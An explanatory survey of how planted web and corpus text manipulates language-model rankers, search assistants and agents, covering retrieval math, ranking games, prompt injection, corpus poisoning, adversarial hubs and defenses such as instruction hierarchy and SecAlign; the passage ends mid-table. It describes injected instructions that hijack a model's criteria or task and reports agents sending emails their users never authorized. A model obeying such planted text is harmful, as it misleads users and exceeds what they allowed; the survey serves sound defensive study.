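# Planted content that wins rankings in language-model systems and overrides their stated objectives

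## How language-model systems choose among competing texts

Language models, programs that continue a sequence of text, now make many small choices for people, such as which web pages to quote, which product to recommend, which essay to mark higher, which applicant to interview and which software tool to run. The model usually has only text that somebody wrote about each option, or candidate, and the writer often benefits if the model picks that candidate. Planted text is text that an outside party places where a language model will read it, to make the model favour that party.

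A shopper might ask a search assistant for a quiet electric kettle under £40 that will last. The assistant rewrites the question into search queries, retrieves pages, reorders them, and passes the top few to a model that writes the reply. It relies on these pages because it has no table of kettles sorted by noise. Kettle makers, shops, reviewers and forum users wrote the pages, and many of them want to sell kettles.

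### From a question to a short list

The rewriting step can turn one question into several. Google's guide for website owners calls this query fan-out. In its example, a question about a weedy lawn becomes separate searches for herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention. The kettle question might become searches for quiet kettles, kettle reliability and kettles under £40. The answer can therefore draw on a page found through a query the shopper never typed.

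Retrieval then has to cut millions of pages down to perhaps a hundred, so it has to be cheap. Keyword retrieval counts words. The usual formula, BM25, adds up a score over the words w of the query:

score = Σ IDF(w) × f(w) × (k₁ + 1) / (f(w) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L / L_avg))

Here f(w) is the number of times the word occurs on the page, IDF(w) is a weight that is higher for rarer words, L is the length of the page, and L_avg is the average page length. The constant b sets how much the formula penalizes long pages, and k₁ sets how quickly the benefit of repeating a word levels off. With k₁ at 1.2, a common value, twenty occurrences of "quiet" on a page of average length add only about twice as much to the score as one.

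Embedding retrieval compares texts by their approximate meaning. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) uses one encoder to turn the question into a vector (a list of numbers) and another to turn each passage into a vector of the same length. It measures their similarity by the dot product, which is calculated by multiplying the numbers pair by pair and adding the results. Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, the first for "about kettles" and the second for "about noise". A query for a quiet kettle at (0.6, 0.8) and a kettle noise test at (0.7, 0.7) give 0.42 + 0.56 = 0.98. The same query and a page on descaling kettles at (0.9, 0.1) give 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, without such clear meanings. The system can compute the passage vectors in advance because they do not depend on the question. It can also find the noise test even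 if the word "quiet" never occurs in it.

Keyword retrieval is old but still competitive. Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, compared a research agent that searched only with BM25 to agents that used embeddings, on a benchmark of 830 hard questions. With GPT-5 as the model for both, the BM25 agent answered 74.6% correctly and the embedding agent 73.0%. They had raised BM25's constant k₁ to 25 to suit long documents. At that setting, twenty occurrences of a word on a page of average length count for nearly twelve times as much as one, so BM25's constants strongly affect how much a page can gain by repeating a word.

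### Four ways to rank the short list

A reranker is a slower model that improves the order of the retrieved pages by reading them together with the query. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Podolak, Janićijević et al., 2025) describes four ways to get a ranking from a language model.

| Method | What the model reads at once | What it returns | Model calls for 100 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | The query and one page | A grade for that page | 100 |
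| Pairwise | The query and two pages | The better of the two | 4,950 to compare every pair |
| Listwise | The query and a window of pages, say 20 | The window in order | 9 for one pass, if the window advances 10 pages at a time |
| Setwise | The query and a small set, say 3 | The best of the set | About 123 to find the top ten |

A pointwise grade can be the probability that the model assigns to "yes" when the prompt asks whether the page answers the query, or it can be a level on a scale. *A Comparative Reproducibility Study of Jev and Leading Reranking Models* (Ebrahimi, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale on which 0 means that a passage has nothing to do with the query, 1 that it seems related but gives no answer, 2 that it gives an unclear or buried answer, and 3 that it is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer. Pairwise and setwise ranking need a sorting algorithm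 to combine the results of many small comparisons into one order. The setwise figure in the table comes from *More Efficient LLM Reranking with Whole-Pool, Setwise, Long-Context Language Models* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which used heapsort, an algorithm that avoids comparing candidates that clearly won't rank near the top.

Newer models can read all hundred passages at once, but the results depend on what they are asked to do. Ebrahimi and colleagues had a model called Jev pick the best of a hundred passages, then ranked the whole list by the probability Jev gave each passage in that single choice. On one set of web searches, this scored 0.551 on a 0-to-1 scale of ranking quality, compared with 0.707 when Jev graded the passages separately. Li and colleagues had models pick repeatedly from the passages that remained, and their larger models scored 0.70 or higher on similar searches.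 The two studies used different models, so their scores are only loosely comparable.

The ranking method determines which texts share a prompt with a planted text. In strict pointwise ranking, a page can affect only its own grade. In the other three methods, it appears alongside its rivals, and its contents can affect how the model treats them. In a whole-pool method, the planted text is in view at every comparison until the model places it. Even pointwise ranking may isolate pages less than its name suggests. To save calls, Ebrahimi and colleagues put twenty passages in each request and asked twenty separate questions about them.

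They also note that production systems still mostly use smaller rerankers, trained on examples of relevant and irrelevant pages, because these are fast. Some take only a query and a page, without written instructions. Planted text can still make such a model rank a page too highly, but there are no instructions for it to override.

Finally, the answering model chooses among texts again when it reads the few remaining pages and recommends a kettle. Research agents, models that search many times before writing a long answer, run these steps in a loop. *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026) describes a design in which the agent issues a sub-query, the reranker keeps a subset of the results, and that subset enters the agent's context, the text available to it as it works. The context then shapes the next sub-query, so a page that wins an early round can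 influence what the agent searches for later. *An Open and Reproducible Deep Research Agent for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) adds a summarizer after the reranker, so the agent works from a digest that another model wrote.

### The same choice outside search

The same structure appears in systems that have no retrieval step and don't resemble search. An automated judge that marks essays out of ten ranks pointwise, with the marking scheme in place of the query. A judge that reads two essays and names the better one ranks pairwise. A recruiter's system that scores CVs against a job description also ranks pointwise, and the applicants write the CVs themselves. An agent that has to book a train may make a setwise choice from a list of tools, each with a name and description written by its maker.

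A language model reads an essay or a CV directly, but it reads a web page only after that page has outranked millions of others.

### Objectives, and why third-party text can reach them

A system's stated objective is the set of criteria that the operator's instructions and the user's request give it for choosing. For the kettle, it is roughly the best value among quiet, durable kettles under £40. Part of that comes from the shopper's request and part from the operator's instructions, which the shopper never sees. Nobody has specified the rest, such as how much extra noise is acceptable for a kettle that lasts a year longer.

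The effective objective is the criterion that best predicts what the system chooses in practice, so finding it requires observing those choices. If an assistant's picks over a thousand shopping questions follow page length more closely than price or noise, its effective objective favours long pages, whatever its instructions. The definition covers only behaviour, not what goes on inside the model. A badly trained reranker will produce a gap between a system's stated and effective objectives even without an attacker.

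An attacker can open such a gap on purpose because the model receives instructions and third-party text as one sequence. The ordinary listwise prompt that Podolak and colleagues print gives the task and the query, then the numbered passages, and then asks for the ranking, so a stranger's web page sits in the middle of the operator's instructions. Software splits the whole prompt into tokens, short pieces of text that the model handles as numbers, and the model predicts each next token from all the tokens before it.

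Prompt injection attacks exploit this arrangement by getting the model to follow instructions in text that the developer meant it to treat only as material. The attack is called indirect prompt injection when the attacker has no access to the system and puts the instructions in something it will later process, such as a web page or a CV with a hidden line. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares the attack with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Programmers largely solved SQL injection by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database engine can never run the data as a command. Language models have no such separation. Developers can mark the untrusted part of a prompt, or train the model to put instructions above anything in the data, and David C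 expects such measures to make attacks harder. But the marks are only more tokens, and he thinks there is a good chance that the problem will never be completely fixed.

### Four ways for planted text to win

Relevance inflation is wording that makes a text score as more relevant to a query than its content warrants. For example, a shop page for a loud kettle can outrank a laboratory's noise test because its headings repeat a shopper's question about kettle noise almost word for word, while the test reports decibels. This can happen even if everything on the shop page is true and no model follows an instruction. Relevance inflation works on BM25 and embeddings as well as on language models.

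False evidence, such as planted claims, reviews or sources, misleads a model that is still pursuing its stated objective. For example, a manufacturer might post thirty fake owner reviews that all call its kettle nearly silent. The assistant weighs noise, price and durability as the shopper asked, but recommends the wrong kettle. A careful human shopper reading the same reviews might well choose the same kettle.

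Criteria change redefines what counts as the best candidate. For example, a product page might include a statement, addressed to AI systems, that the best kettle is the one with the most lid colours. If the statement works, the assistant still compares kettles, perhaps carefully, but by their number of lid colours.

Task replacement uses an instruction to make the model do something other than its assigned task. Here, the page contains an instruction to stop comparing kettles and name this one. If the model complies, the other pages have no effect on its answer, because it is no longer judging kettles by any standard.

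Only criteria change and task replacement alter the system's objective. With relevance inflation and false evidence, the system still chooses by its intended standard but misjudges how well each candidate meets it. The shopper sees a confident recommendation of the wrong kettle in all four cases, but the remedies differ. Better sources and fact-checking help against invented reviews, but they don't correct a model that has adopted someone else's standard, because it will apply that standard to good evidence too.

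In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) call task replacement "decision objective hijacking" and criteria change "decision criteria hijacking". They took both names from experiments by Qian and colleagues (2025). The names can be misleading because changing the criteria also changes the objective.

Criteria change has no sharp boundary. Honest buying guides also contain advice on what to look for, and a shopper who asked for a kettle that "will last" may be glad to learn that the lid hinge usually breaks first. That advice fills in a standard the request left open, whereas the lid-colour passage overrides one the request had settled. Real pages will fall between these two cases, and people who classify attacks have to judge which side they are on.

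People were trying to influence machine rankings long before language models. Search engine optimization (SEO) is the work of making a page rank higher in search results, and much of it is harmless or useful, such as writing clear headings and making pages load quickly. The disreputable kind was called spamdexing by 1996. Google's current spam policies still list the classic methods of stuffing a page with keywords, hiding text from human visitors, and buying or trading links so that a page looks more popular than it is. Each method inflates a signal that the ranking formula uses. Site owners and search engines have been adjusting to each other ever since, and theorists model this contest as a game. Once assistants began to write answers, the goal shifted from ranking high in a list to appearing in the answer. In 2023 researchers coined the term generative engine optimization (GEO) for writing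 or placing content so that AI-generated answers cite or recommend it. Search Engine Roundtable's *Prompt Injection Added To Bing Webmaster Guidelines* (2024) recorded that Microsoft's search engine Bing had banned prompt injection on web pages by mid-2024, with delisting as a possible penalty. According to Search Engine Journal, Bing's guidelines named GEO as a legitimate practice in February 2026, advised site owners to state facts directly and keep each page to one topic, and gave prompt injection a full section of its own. On 15 May, Google (2026) published its guide for website owners, which says that optimizing for AI answers is still SEO and that owners need not write in any special way for AI systems. On the same day Google made explicit that its spam policies cover AI-generated answers. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) pointed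 out that this clarification added no new rules.

### How researchers measure a win

The most common measure is attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which the planted text gets the outcome its author wanted. The rate depends on how the test sets up those cases. In the procedure that Yin and colleagues follow, the experimenter first runs each case without planted text, then adds it to a candidate that the model had not chosen, and counts a success if that candidate now comes first. The count excludes cases in which the model gives no usable output.

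That procedure always shows the model the planted text. On the open web, the text may not reach the model, and whether it does is called exposure. If a planted page reaches the model in 10 of 100 searches and wins in 8 of those 10, its ASR is 80% given exposure and 8% overall. A reader who does not know which figure a study reports can be wrong by a factor of ten.

Some pages reach the model but lead to no citation or mention in its answer. A citation is a reference or link to a page. A mention is the appearance of a product or brand name, with or without a link, and may be worth more than a citation to a kettle maker. Hsu and colleagues logged the stages separately for their research agent. With GPT-5.5 as the model, the agent's searches returned 94.7% of the documents needed to answer the questions. The agent looked at excerpts from 73.6% of them and opened or cited 58.9%. Planted documents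 may be used more or less often than these useful ones, but the figures give an idea of how many documents a system can drop between search and answer.

ASR measures whether an attack succeeded but gives little information about how much it harmed the user's results. To measure that harm, researchers compare the ranking's nDCG before and after the attack. nDCG is a 0-to-1 score for how well results are ordered by true relevance. Human assessors grade each document's relevance, commonly from 0 to 3. A document with grade rel has a gain of 2^rel − 1, which is divided by log₂(position + 1) so that a good document counts for less the lower it ranks. nDCG is the sum of these values over the list, divided by the sum for the best possible order. nDCG@10 counts only the first ten results.

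Three documents with relevance 3, 2 and 0 have gains of 7, 3 and 0. The logarithms for the three positions are 1, 1.585 and 2.

- In the right order the sum is 7/1 + 3/1.585 + 0/2 = 8.89, and nDCG is 1.
- With the irrelevant document promoted to first place, the sum is 0/1 + 7/1.585 + 3/2 = 5.92, and nDCG is 5.92 / 8.89, or about 0.67.

Some studies, including Ebrahimi and colleagues', use the relevance grade itself as the gain, which here gives 0.68. Li and colleagues measured an nDCG@10 of 0.493 for BM25 alone on two sets of web searches, and about 0.7 after reranking with their larger models. An attack that lowers nDCG@10 by 0.2 would erase the improvement from reranking.

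An attack can succeed without a large drop in nDCG. If the planted text lifts the document of relevance 2 above the one of relevance 3, the attack succeeds completely, but nDCG falls only to 0.83. If it lifts one irrelevant page above another, the attack may still count as a success, but nDCG does not change.

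## What theory predicts about ranking contests and injected instructions

ASR and nDCG describe a single ranking, but on the web, publishers who lose can see who won and rewrite their pages before the next search. Game theorists, many of them at the Technion in Israel, have modelled this contest for about a decade, mostly with honest rewriting in mind. More recently, security researchers have developed a theory of injected instructions. They argue that no fixed rule can block every injected instruction without also blocking some requests that an agent should carry out.

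### Ranking as a game

*Competitive Search* (Kurland and Tennenholtz, 2022) describes ranking as a game between publishers, meaning anyone who writes a page and wants it to rank high. A publisher's strategy is the document it writes. The ranker is a mediator, which doesn't compete but whose rule determines each document's reward. Publishers respond to each ranking by changing their documents, and the theory predicts where this process will settle, if it settles. That point is a Nash equilibrium, a set of documents from which no publisher would gain by changing only its own.

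Most rankers follow some version of the probability ranking principle, which sorts documents by the probability that each is relevant to the query, using everything the system knows. Robertson (1977), in *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR*, showed that the principle holds only under certain assumptions. The main problem he found is that it treats each document independently, so a ranker might fill the first ten places with ten copies of one good page. Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2017), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting*, questioned another assumption, that documents stay the same after they are ranked.

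Their simplest game has two publishers, allows one topic per document, and rewards only first place. Suppose 70 of 100 users search for topic A and 30 for topic B. If both publishers write on the same topic, each comes first half the time. The table gives the number of users each publisher wins, with the first publisher's number first.

| | Second publisher writes on A | Second publisher writes on B |
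|---|---|---|
| **First publisher writes on A** | 35, 35 | 70, 30 |
| **First publisher writes on B** | 30, 70 | 15, 15 |

Topic A attracts more users whatever the other publisher does, so both write on A, and the 30 users searching for B find nothing. This happens only when more than two thirds of searches are for A. With a 60/40 split, a publisher who shares A gets 30 users and would get 40 by moving to B.

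Ben Basat and colleagues measure the loss by the price of anarchy, which is the best possible total divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. Here it is 100/70, or 1.43. They prove that it never exceeds 1.5 in this game if the ranker follows the probability ranking principle, and that no other ranking rule can guarantee a lower limit. With only two topics, no other rule would serve the users better. Competition leaves the 30 users without an answer, and a better ranker would not help them.

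The principle fails when publishers differ in skill. Suppose 60 users want topic A and 40 want topic B. A strong publisher satisfies every reader on either topic, while a weak publisher satisfies half its readers on A and a tenth on B. Each publisher earns one point per satisfied reader.

- If the ranker always puts the better text first, the strong publisher writes on A and earns 60. The weak publisher would earn nothing there, so it writes on B and earns 4. In total, 64 users get what they wanted.
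- If the ranker picks at random among the texts on the right topic, the weak publisher does better on A whatever its rival does. The strong publisher would earn only 30 by sharing A, so it moves to B and earns 40. The weak publisher earns 30, and 70 users get what they wanted.

The random ranker does better here, although it would give worse answers on any topic that both rankers covered. Ben Basat and colleagues prove that randomness can help users in some, but not all, of their games.

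Documents that cover two topics can cause a similar failure. Kurland and Tennenholtz give the example of a page that covers a common topic, A, and another topic, B, that no other page covers. If the page doesn't rank well for A, its publisher may cut B to make the page more focused. For example, a publisher might cut the web's only good section on hard water from a kettle review to help the review's noise test rank higher. People who search for B then find nothing, even though the publisher was honest and the ranker measured relevance correctly. One remedy is a ranker that sometimes puts the broader of two similarly relevant pages first, which gives the publisher a reason to keep B.

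### Why losers copy winners

Unlike the publishers in those games, real publishers have to use past rankings to infer how the ranker works. *Information retrieval meets game theory* (Raifer, Raiber and colleagues, 2017) gave a game-theoretic reason why they copy the winner. Its ranker is single-peaked, meaning that a page's score rises with, for example, the number of times it uses a query word, up to some peak, and then falls because the page looks stuffed. The publishers don't know where the peak is. A publisher's regret is the gap between what it earned and the most it could have earned had it known. A minimax-regret publisher picks the document whose worst possible regret is smallest.

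Two publishers compete for one point, which they split if they tie. The winner used the word "quiet" eight times and the loser three times, so the loser knows that the peak is above three. If the loser also uses the word eight times, and the winner doesn't change its count, the loser gets half a point and its regret is at most half a point. If it tries twelve, the peak may be at five, and it gets nothing when it could have won outright. If it tries six, the peak may be at twenty, and it again gets nothing. Every number except eight carries a possible regret of a full point. Once the loser has copied the winner, the winner faces the same calculation and stays at eight.

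Copying spreads whatever the winning page contains, whether or not it helped the page win. Kurland and Tennenholtz warn that fake news on a top-ranked page can spread this way. An assistant that later reads five kettle pages with the same invented noise figure might mistake them for independent sources.

If publishers compete for several queries at once, the contest may never settle. Nachimovsky and Raiber (2024), in *Competitive Retrieval*, let each of n publishers divide one document among m queries. A document scores highest on a query when it gives that query a share p of its space. A stable set of documents exists exactly when

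p ≤ 1 / max(⌈2m/n − 1⌉, 1)

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For two publishers and three queries the limit is 1/2. Above it, no document can reach the peak on two queries at once. Whatever one publisher writes, the other can then win two of the three queries by giving those two slightly more space, and its rival can answer in the same way. An assistant that splits one question into several searches sets up this kind of contest, so kettle pages might keep changing for reasons that have nothing to do with kettles.

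### Contests among people and language models

Nachimovsky and Raiber also ran contests with 84 students from an information retrieval course. Each student played three games of ten rounds. Each game had five participants, two or three of them students and the rest bots. Each participant wrote a text of up to 150 words, trying to rank highly for three wordings of the same question. After every round the students saw all the texts and their ranks, but they never learned the ranking rule. They earned bonus marks for high ranks.

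Texts that had lost at least four rounds in a row before winning mostly became more like the winners, for example in length and in how often they used the query words. Students who could use AI tools copied less closely, but 24 of the 44 prompts they shared with the researchers included a previous winning text. The rankers in these contests were not single-peaked, so the results are better evidence for the prediction that people copy winners than for the explanation of why they do.

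About two thirds of the winning texts won on all three wordings of the question when the ranker was built from nine features of the text, but fewer than 9% did when it was BERT, an older neural model. A planted page that wins on one wording may therefore lose on another.

Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025), in *CSP*, built a simulator in which language models replace the students. They compared games among four Llama 3.1 authors with a seven-round contest among groups of four students, using the same ranker. In both, each new winner resembled the last one more closely as the rounds went on, and the models' texts were more alike than the students' throughout. Outright copying differed only slightly. By the seventh round, a group of students had 3.8 distinct texts on average, and a group of models had 3.6 or 3.75, depending on the prompt. Over 30 rounds, groups of five Gemma 2 authors fell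 to about 2.5 distinct texts. But the authors in each game were all the same model with different personas, which would make their texts similar even without copying. Instructing the models not to copy produced more distinct texts, but annotators mostly rated the winning ones lower in quality and relevance.

Models also do well against people. In *White Hat Search Engine Optimization using Large Language Models*, Bardas, Mordo and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite individual texts from past student contests. The rewritten texts gained between 24% and 35% of the places they could have gained, while the students' own next versions fell in the rankings. But those students could not respond to the rewrites. In a live three-round contest, the two best bots gained 10% and 5%, compared with 3% and −1% for the students they faced. The paper reports no statistical significance for these differences.

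Training widens a model author's advantage. In *RLRF*, Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025) trained small models on feedback from a ranker. The best one won 60% of rounds against authors built on other models, where chance would give 20%. Versions of it won 27% to 58% of rounds with rankers not used in its training. In most rounds it also stayed closer to its original text than untrained authors did, so it was not winning simply by making more things up. In *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval*, Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2025) found that a model author raises its document's rank more when the ranker runs on the same model. If many search systems share one model, a publisher can gain this advantage by using it too. All these experiments used models that are weak by the standards of late 2026, so publishers can probably do more now than the results show.

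A ranker can discourage copying by rewarding variety, but this can make competition between publishers unstable. In *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification*, Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) proved that two common methods of diversifying results do not guarantee that publishers reach an equilibrium, and showed how to design diversified rankings that do.

### The argument that agents may always be vulnerable

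In all of these games, publishers can try to score well under the ranker's rule but can't change it. An injected instruction does change the rule, so the games don't cover criteria change or task replacement. The most ambitious theory of those attacks is in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026). The paper mainly covers agents that act for a user, such as email assistants. It builds on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, contextual integrity, which holds that a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its context. These norms cover who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and on what authority it moves. The paper applies the same test to an agent's actions, and its argument has four steps.

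1. **Norms depend on context.** An email asks for a travel refund and mentions that the head of department has approved it. Whether the agent should pay depends on whether the head really did, and the presence of an instruction in the email doesn't settle that.
2. **An attacker can forge context.** For any feature of the context, the attacker can supply a false value that would make the action appropriate if it were true.
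3. **The agent cannot verify everything.** Some forged requests will therefore look exactly like genuine ones.
4. **A stricter norm blocks both.** An agent that refuses the forged request must also refuse the genuine one, because it has the same information in both cases.

Let p be the probability that the agent acts on what it sees. It wrongly obeys the forged request with probability p and wrongly refuses the genuine one with probability 1 − p. These error rates add to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more.

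The theorem is hard to dispute, but it assumes that such a pair of requests exists, which is the point most in doubt. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge this, and accept that a trusted check, such as a signed message or a question to the user, removes the ambiguity for the claims it covers. The word "always" in their title depends on a forecast that unverifiable claims will become more common as agents work with less supervision. The operator can also still choose which error to accept. If 10 of 1,000 identical-looking refund requests are forged, refusing them all blocks 990 honest people, while paying them all loses 10 refunds. If the refunds are small, a shop might reasonably pay them all.

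The main experiment used an email assistant whose user had not authorized it to send anything. An attacker model wrote emails meant to make the assistant reply anyway, and revised them after each failure. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 0.67% for emails without this revision. The successful emails most often included a forged earlier message from the user. The best of them also worked unchanged on other models, from 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 to 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro. These high rates come from a setup in which the assistant could not check who had written the quoted message and was instructed not to ask the user before sending. The experiment assumed that the agent cannot verify the context, so it doesn't measure how often that is true in practice.

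Another of their tests counts somewhat against the fourth step. They gave agents email threads that each contained one request the user had authorized and one the user had not. GPT-5.2 carried out the unauthorized request in 65% of threads, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that messages to outsiders needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. This rule had almost no effect on the authorized work, because the agents could tell the two requests apart.

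### Separating instructions from data

The main defense against prompt injection is to train models, or format their prompts, so that they follow instructions only from the trusted parts of the prompt. The instruction hierarchy trains a model to put the developer's instructions above the user's, and both above anything in web pages or tool outputs. StruQ puts the request and the data in separately marked fields and trains the model to ignore instructions in the data field. SecAlign uses pairs of answers to train the model to prefer one that responds to the user's request over one that follows an injected instruction.

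These methods challenge the first step of the argument, that norms depend on context. If a task never calls for following instructions in the data, the model can ignore them all, however plausible, without losing a legitimate request. Reranking is nearly such a task, since an assistant ranking kettles has no reason to follow instructions on a product page. But an email assistant's user may well want it to act on what colleagues write. Separating instructions from data should therefore block fewer legitimate requests in search than in email, though only tests can show how well search agents resist hidden commands.

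Separating instructions from page content does not stop forged context. A page with an invented laboratory result contains no instruction, and the assistant has to read it as evidence. The remedy is to verify the result, for instance by looking for it on the laboratory's own site. Both remedies have trouble with content that changes the assistant's ranking criteria, because an assistant that ignored all advice from buying guides would give worse answers.

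Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared a SecAlign version of Llama 3.3 70B with the ordinary model. Neither model sent an unauthorized email in response to 4,300 injections that people had written for a public challenge, so the test could not show any improvement from SecAlign. When the instructions also asked for a warning about suspicious content, the ordinary model flagged 89.8% of the injections and the SecAlign model flagged 54.6%. A model that has learned to disregard injected text may be less useful for reporting it.

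They then used 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in one clause. One email in each pair falsely claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply, and the other said only that an automated reply would be fine. The user had asked only for something like a summary, so the assistant should not have replied to any of the emails. The ordinary model replied to 54.0% of the emails with the false claim and 49.8% of the others. SecAlign replied to 88.2% and 85.1%. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian conclude that the safety training made the model's decisions worse, and suggest that it may have clashed with their instructions, which allowed sending when appropriate. But the false claim raised the reply rate by only about four percentage points for the ordinary model and three for SecAlign. SecAlign replied much more often to both versions, and the false claim had no greater effect on it than on the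 ordinary model.

They also tested Meta's two injection classifiers, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, on the same pairs. The classifiers scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the false claims from the neutral clauses, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifiers received only the email, not the user's request, so they could not determine whether a claim of permission was true. All of this evidence comes from critics of separation, who tested only one model trained to resist injections and used paired emails written by a language model. Their results show that separation can have side effects, but they are weak evidence for abandoning it.

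### What the models leave out

The basic ranking game excludes most kinds of planted text. Ben Basat and colleagues assume that the ranker knows which documents are truly relevant, which rules out relevance inflation. They also assume that a publisher earns exactly what its readers gain, so no publisher can profit by deceiving them. Kurland and Tennenholtz say that future models should drop both assumptions. Each publisher in the game has a single document, rewrites it at no cost and faces no penalty, whereas a real seller can post under many names and a search engine can delist it. The game also rewards only the top-ranked document, although an answering model may read several pages and combine them. Reinman and colleagues reward lower places too, but still assume that publishers and users want the same thing.

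Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem concerns one agent deciding whether to take one action. It doesn't account for how often attackers try, how much effort a convincing forgery takes, or how much harm a mistake does. A ranker also chooses among candidates, so a forged claim must beat rival claims, some of which may also be forged. Neither theory covers sellers who all plant instructions against one another, although experiments on product pages have found a prisoner's dilemma in which each seller gains by manipulating the system but all do worse when everyone does it.

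## Laboratory tests of retrieval

Defenses that separate instructions from data start to work only after planted text has been retrieved and given to the model, but most planted text would probably never be retrieved. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, planted documents containing an injected command in 11 standard test collections, which ranged from 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. They ran 100 ordinary queries on each collection, and no query brought a plain command into the top five results. When they added a few words chosen to make the document resemble one known query, it reached the top five nearly every time on most collections. Tests that put planted text straight into the prompt do not measure whether it would be retrieved.

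### Why similarity search returns pages without the answer

An embedding compresses a whole passage into one vector, which preserves some features of the passage better than others. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of documents that differed in one respect, using 250 queries for each comparison. The retrievers, the models that do the first search, gave higher scores to documents that were shorter, had the key sentence at the start, spelled a name exactly as the query did, or repeated the name. Several of these effects were stronger than the effect of containing the answer.

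They then combined the biases. One document was short and named the subject three times but did not answer the question. The other had the answer in the middle of eight unrelated sentences. Eight retrievers chose the document with the answer between 0.4% and 8% of the time. The comparison is harsh on the retrievers, since a document mostly about something else is a poor search result even if it contains the answer. Still, a page could evidently score well for a question about a kettle's noise by naming the kettle often and giving no noise figure.

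Retrievers also favour answers that their underlying language models rate as probable. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) tested eight retrievers on pairs of one-sentence passages that were identical except for the answer. The more probable an answer was under a retriever's language model, the more the retriever favoured the passage containing it, with correlations from 0.21 to 0.52. The correlation was weaker (0.13 to 0.30) but still present when the passage with the more probable answer was about the wrong relation, such as where somebody worked instead of where they were born. If this carries over to shopping, pages about famous kettle brands would have an advantage, whoever wrote them.

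### Hubs

A hub is a document whose vector lies close to those of many queries, so it turns up in searches that have little to do with it. An antihub is a document that never turns up. Both arise by accident when vectors have many dimensions, and *scikit-hubness* (2019) lists odd music recommendations as one consequence.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Take 100 queries, scale their vectors to length one, and suppose that the similarity (dot product) of any two is 0.25. A document pointing in their average direction has a similarity to each query of

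√((1 + 99 × 0.25) / 100) ≈ 0.51

The planted content is about twice as similar to every query as the queries are to one another, and it outranks any relevant page that scores below 0.51.

*HypRAG* (2026) reports a test in which 6,980 queries each retrieved ten passages from a collection of 100,000. With one method of building the vectors, the queries never retrieved 97.45% of the passages, and about 2,550 passages made up all the results. Some of this was unavoidable, since the queries could retrieve at most 69,800 different passages, leaving out at least 30% of the collection. The paper argues against that method, and results in ordinary systems may be less concentrated.

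An attacker can also make a hub on purpose. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), who knew the embedding model, slightly altered an image to bring it close to 100 sample captions. It became the top result for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test captions, while the most common accidental hub was the top result for 102. The figure doesn't carry over to web pages, because altered words are much easier to notice than small changes to an image.

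Scanning a whole index can expose hubs. Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, built a scanner that runs many sample queries and flags documents that come up unusually often or for unrelated topics. It found 90% of the planted hubs when it could flag 0.2% of the index, and all of them at 0.4%. In an index of a million documents, that would leave 2,000 to 4,000 to check. The general scan missed hubs aimed at a single topic, which the scanner caught only when it searched topic by topic. It is not designed to find pages written for one question, which are not hubs, yet a kettle seller may need to win only a few questions. *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026) argues that checking documents as they enter an index cannot by itself contain a coordinated group of planted ones.

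### When the attacker can write to the corpus

Research on planting answers in a search collection grew quickly after *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024). They attacked retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from texts that a search step supplies. For each question, they planted five texts of false evidence in a collection of 2.7 million texts, and the system gave the attacker's chosen answer to 97% of the questions. They also set out two conditions for a successful attack, which later work has kept. The system must retrieve the planted text, and the text must lead the model to the attacker's answer.

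The attack assumes that the attacker can add texts to the corpus but not read it. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that malicious editors could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. Adding texts to a company's private files is harder for an outsider. The attack also plants five texts per question, which is a lot when the model reads only a handful. Chang and colleagues report a 58% success rate for the same method with one planted text and Llama 2 7B answering.

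In their own tests, the size of the collection made no visible difference, but competition from clean documents did. On MS MARCO, a collection of web passages with real search queries, the fifth-best clean document had an average similarity to the query of 0.75 when the attack succeeded and 0.82 when it failed. This suggests that a planted page has a better chance on an obscure question about kettle hinges than on "best kettle", which thousands of pages already address.

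Knowing which embedding model the system uses also helps an attacker. Text tuned to one small open model reached the top five on OpenAI's model only 10% of the time, while text tuned to OpenAI's model did so an average of 74% of the time across the models tested.

### Good passages with something else attached

A passage that deserves to rank highly can also contain planted text. In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) inserted random sentences into relevant passages and queries into passages on unrelated topics. They tested five retrievers, four rerankers and two language models that grade relevance from 0 to 3. The table gives ranges across the models, with GPT-4o as the judge.

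| Altered passage | Retrievers: in the top five | Rerankers: in the top five | GPT-4o: grade of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant, with one unrelated sentence at the end | 54–84% | 88–97% | 31% |
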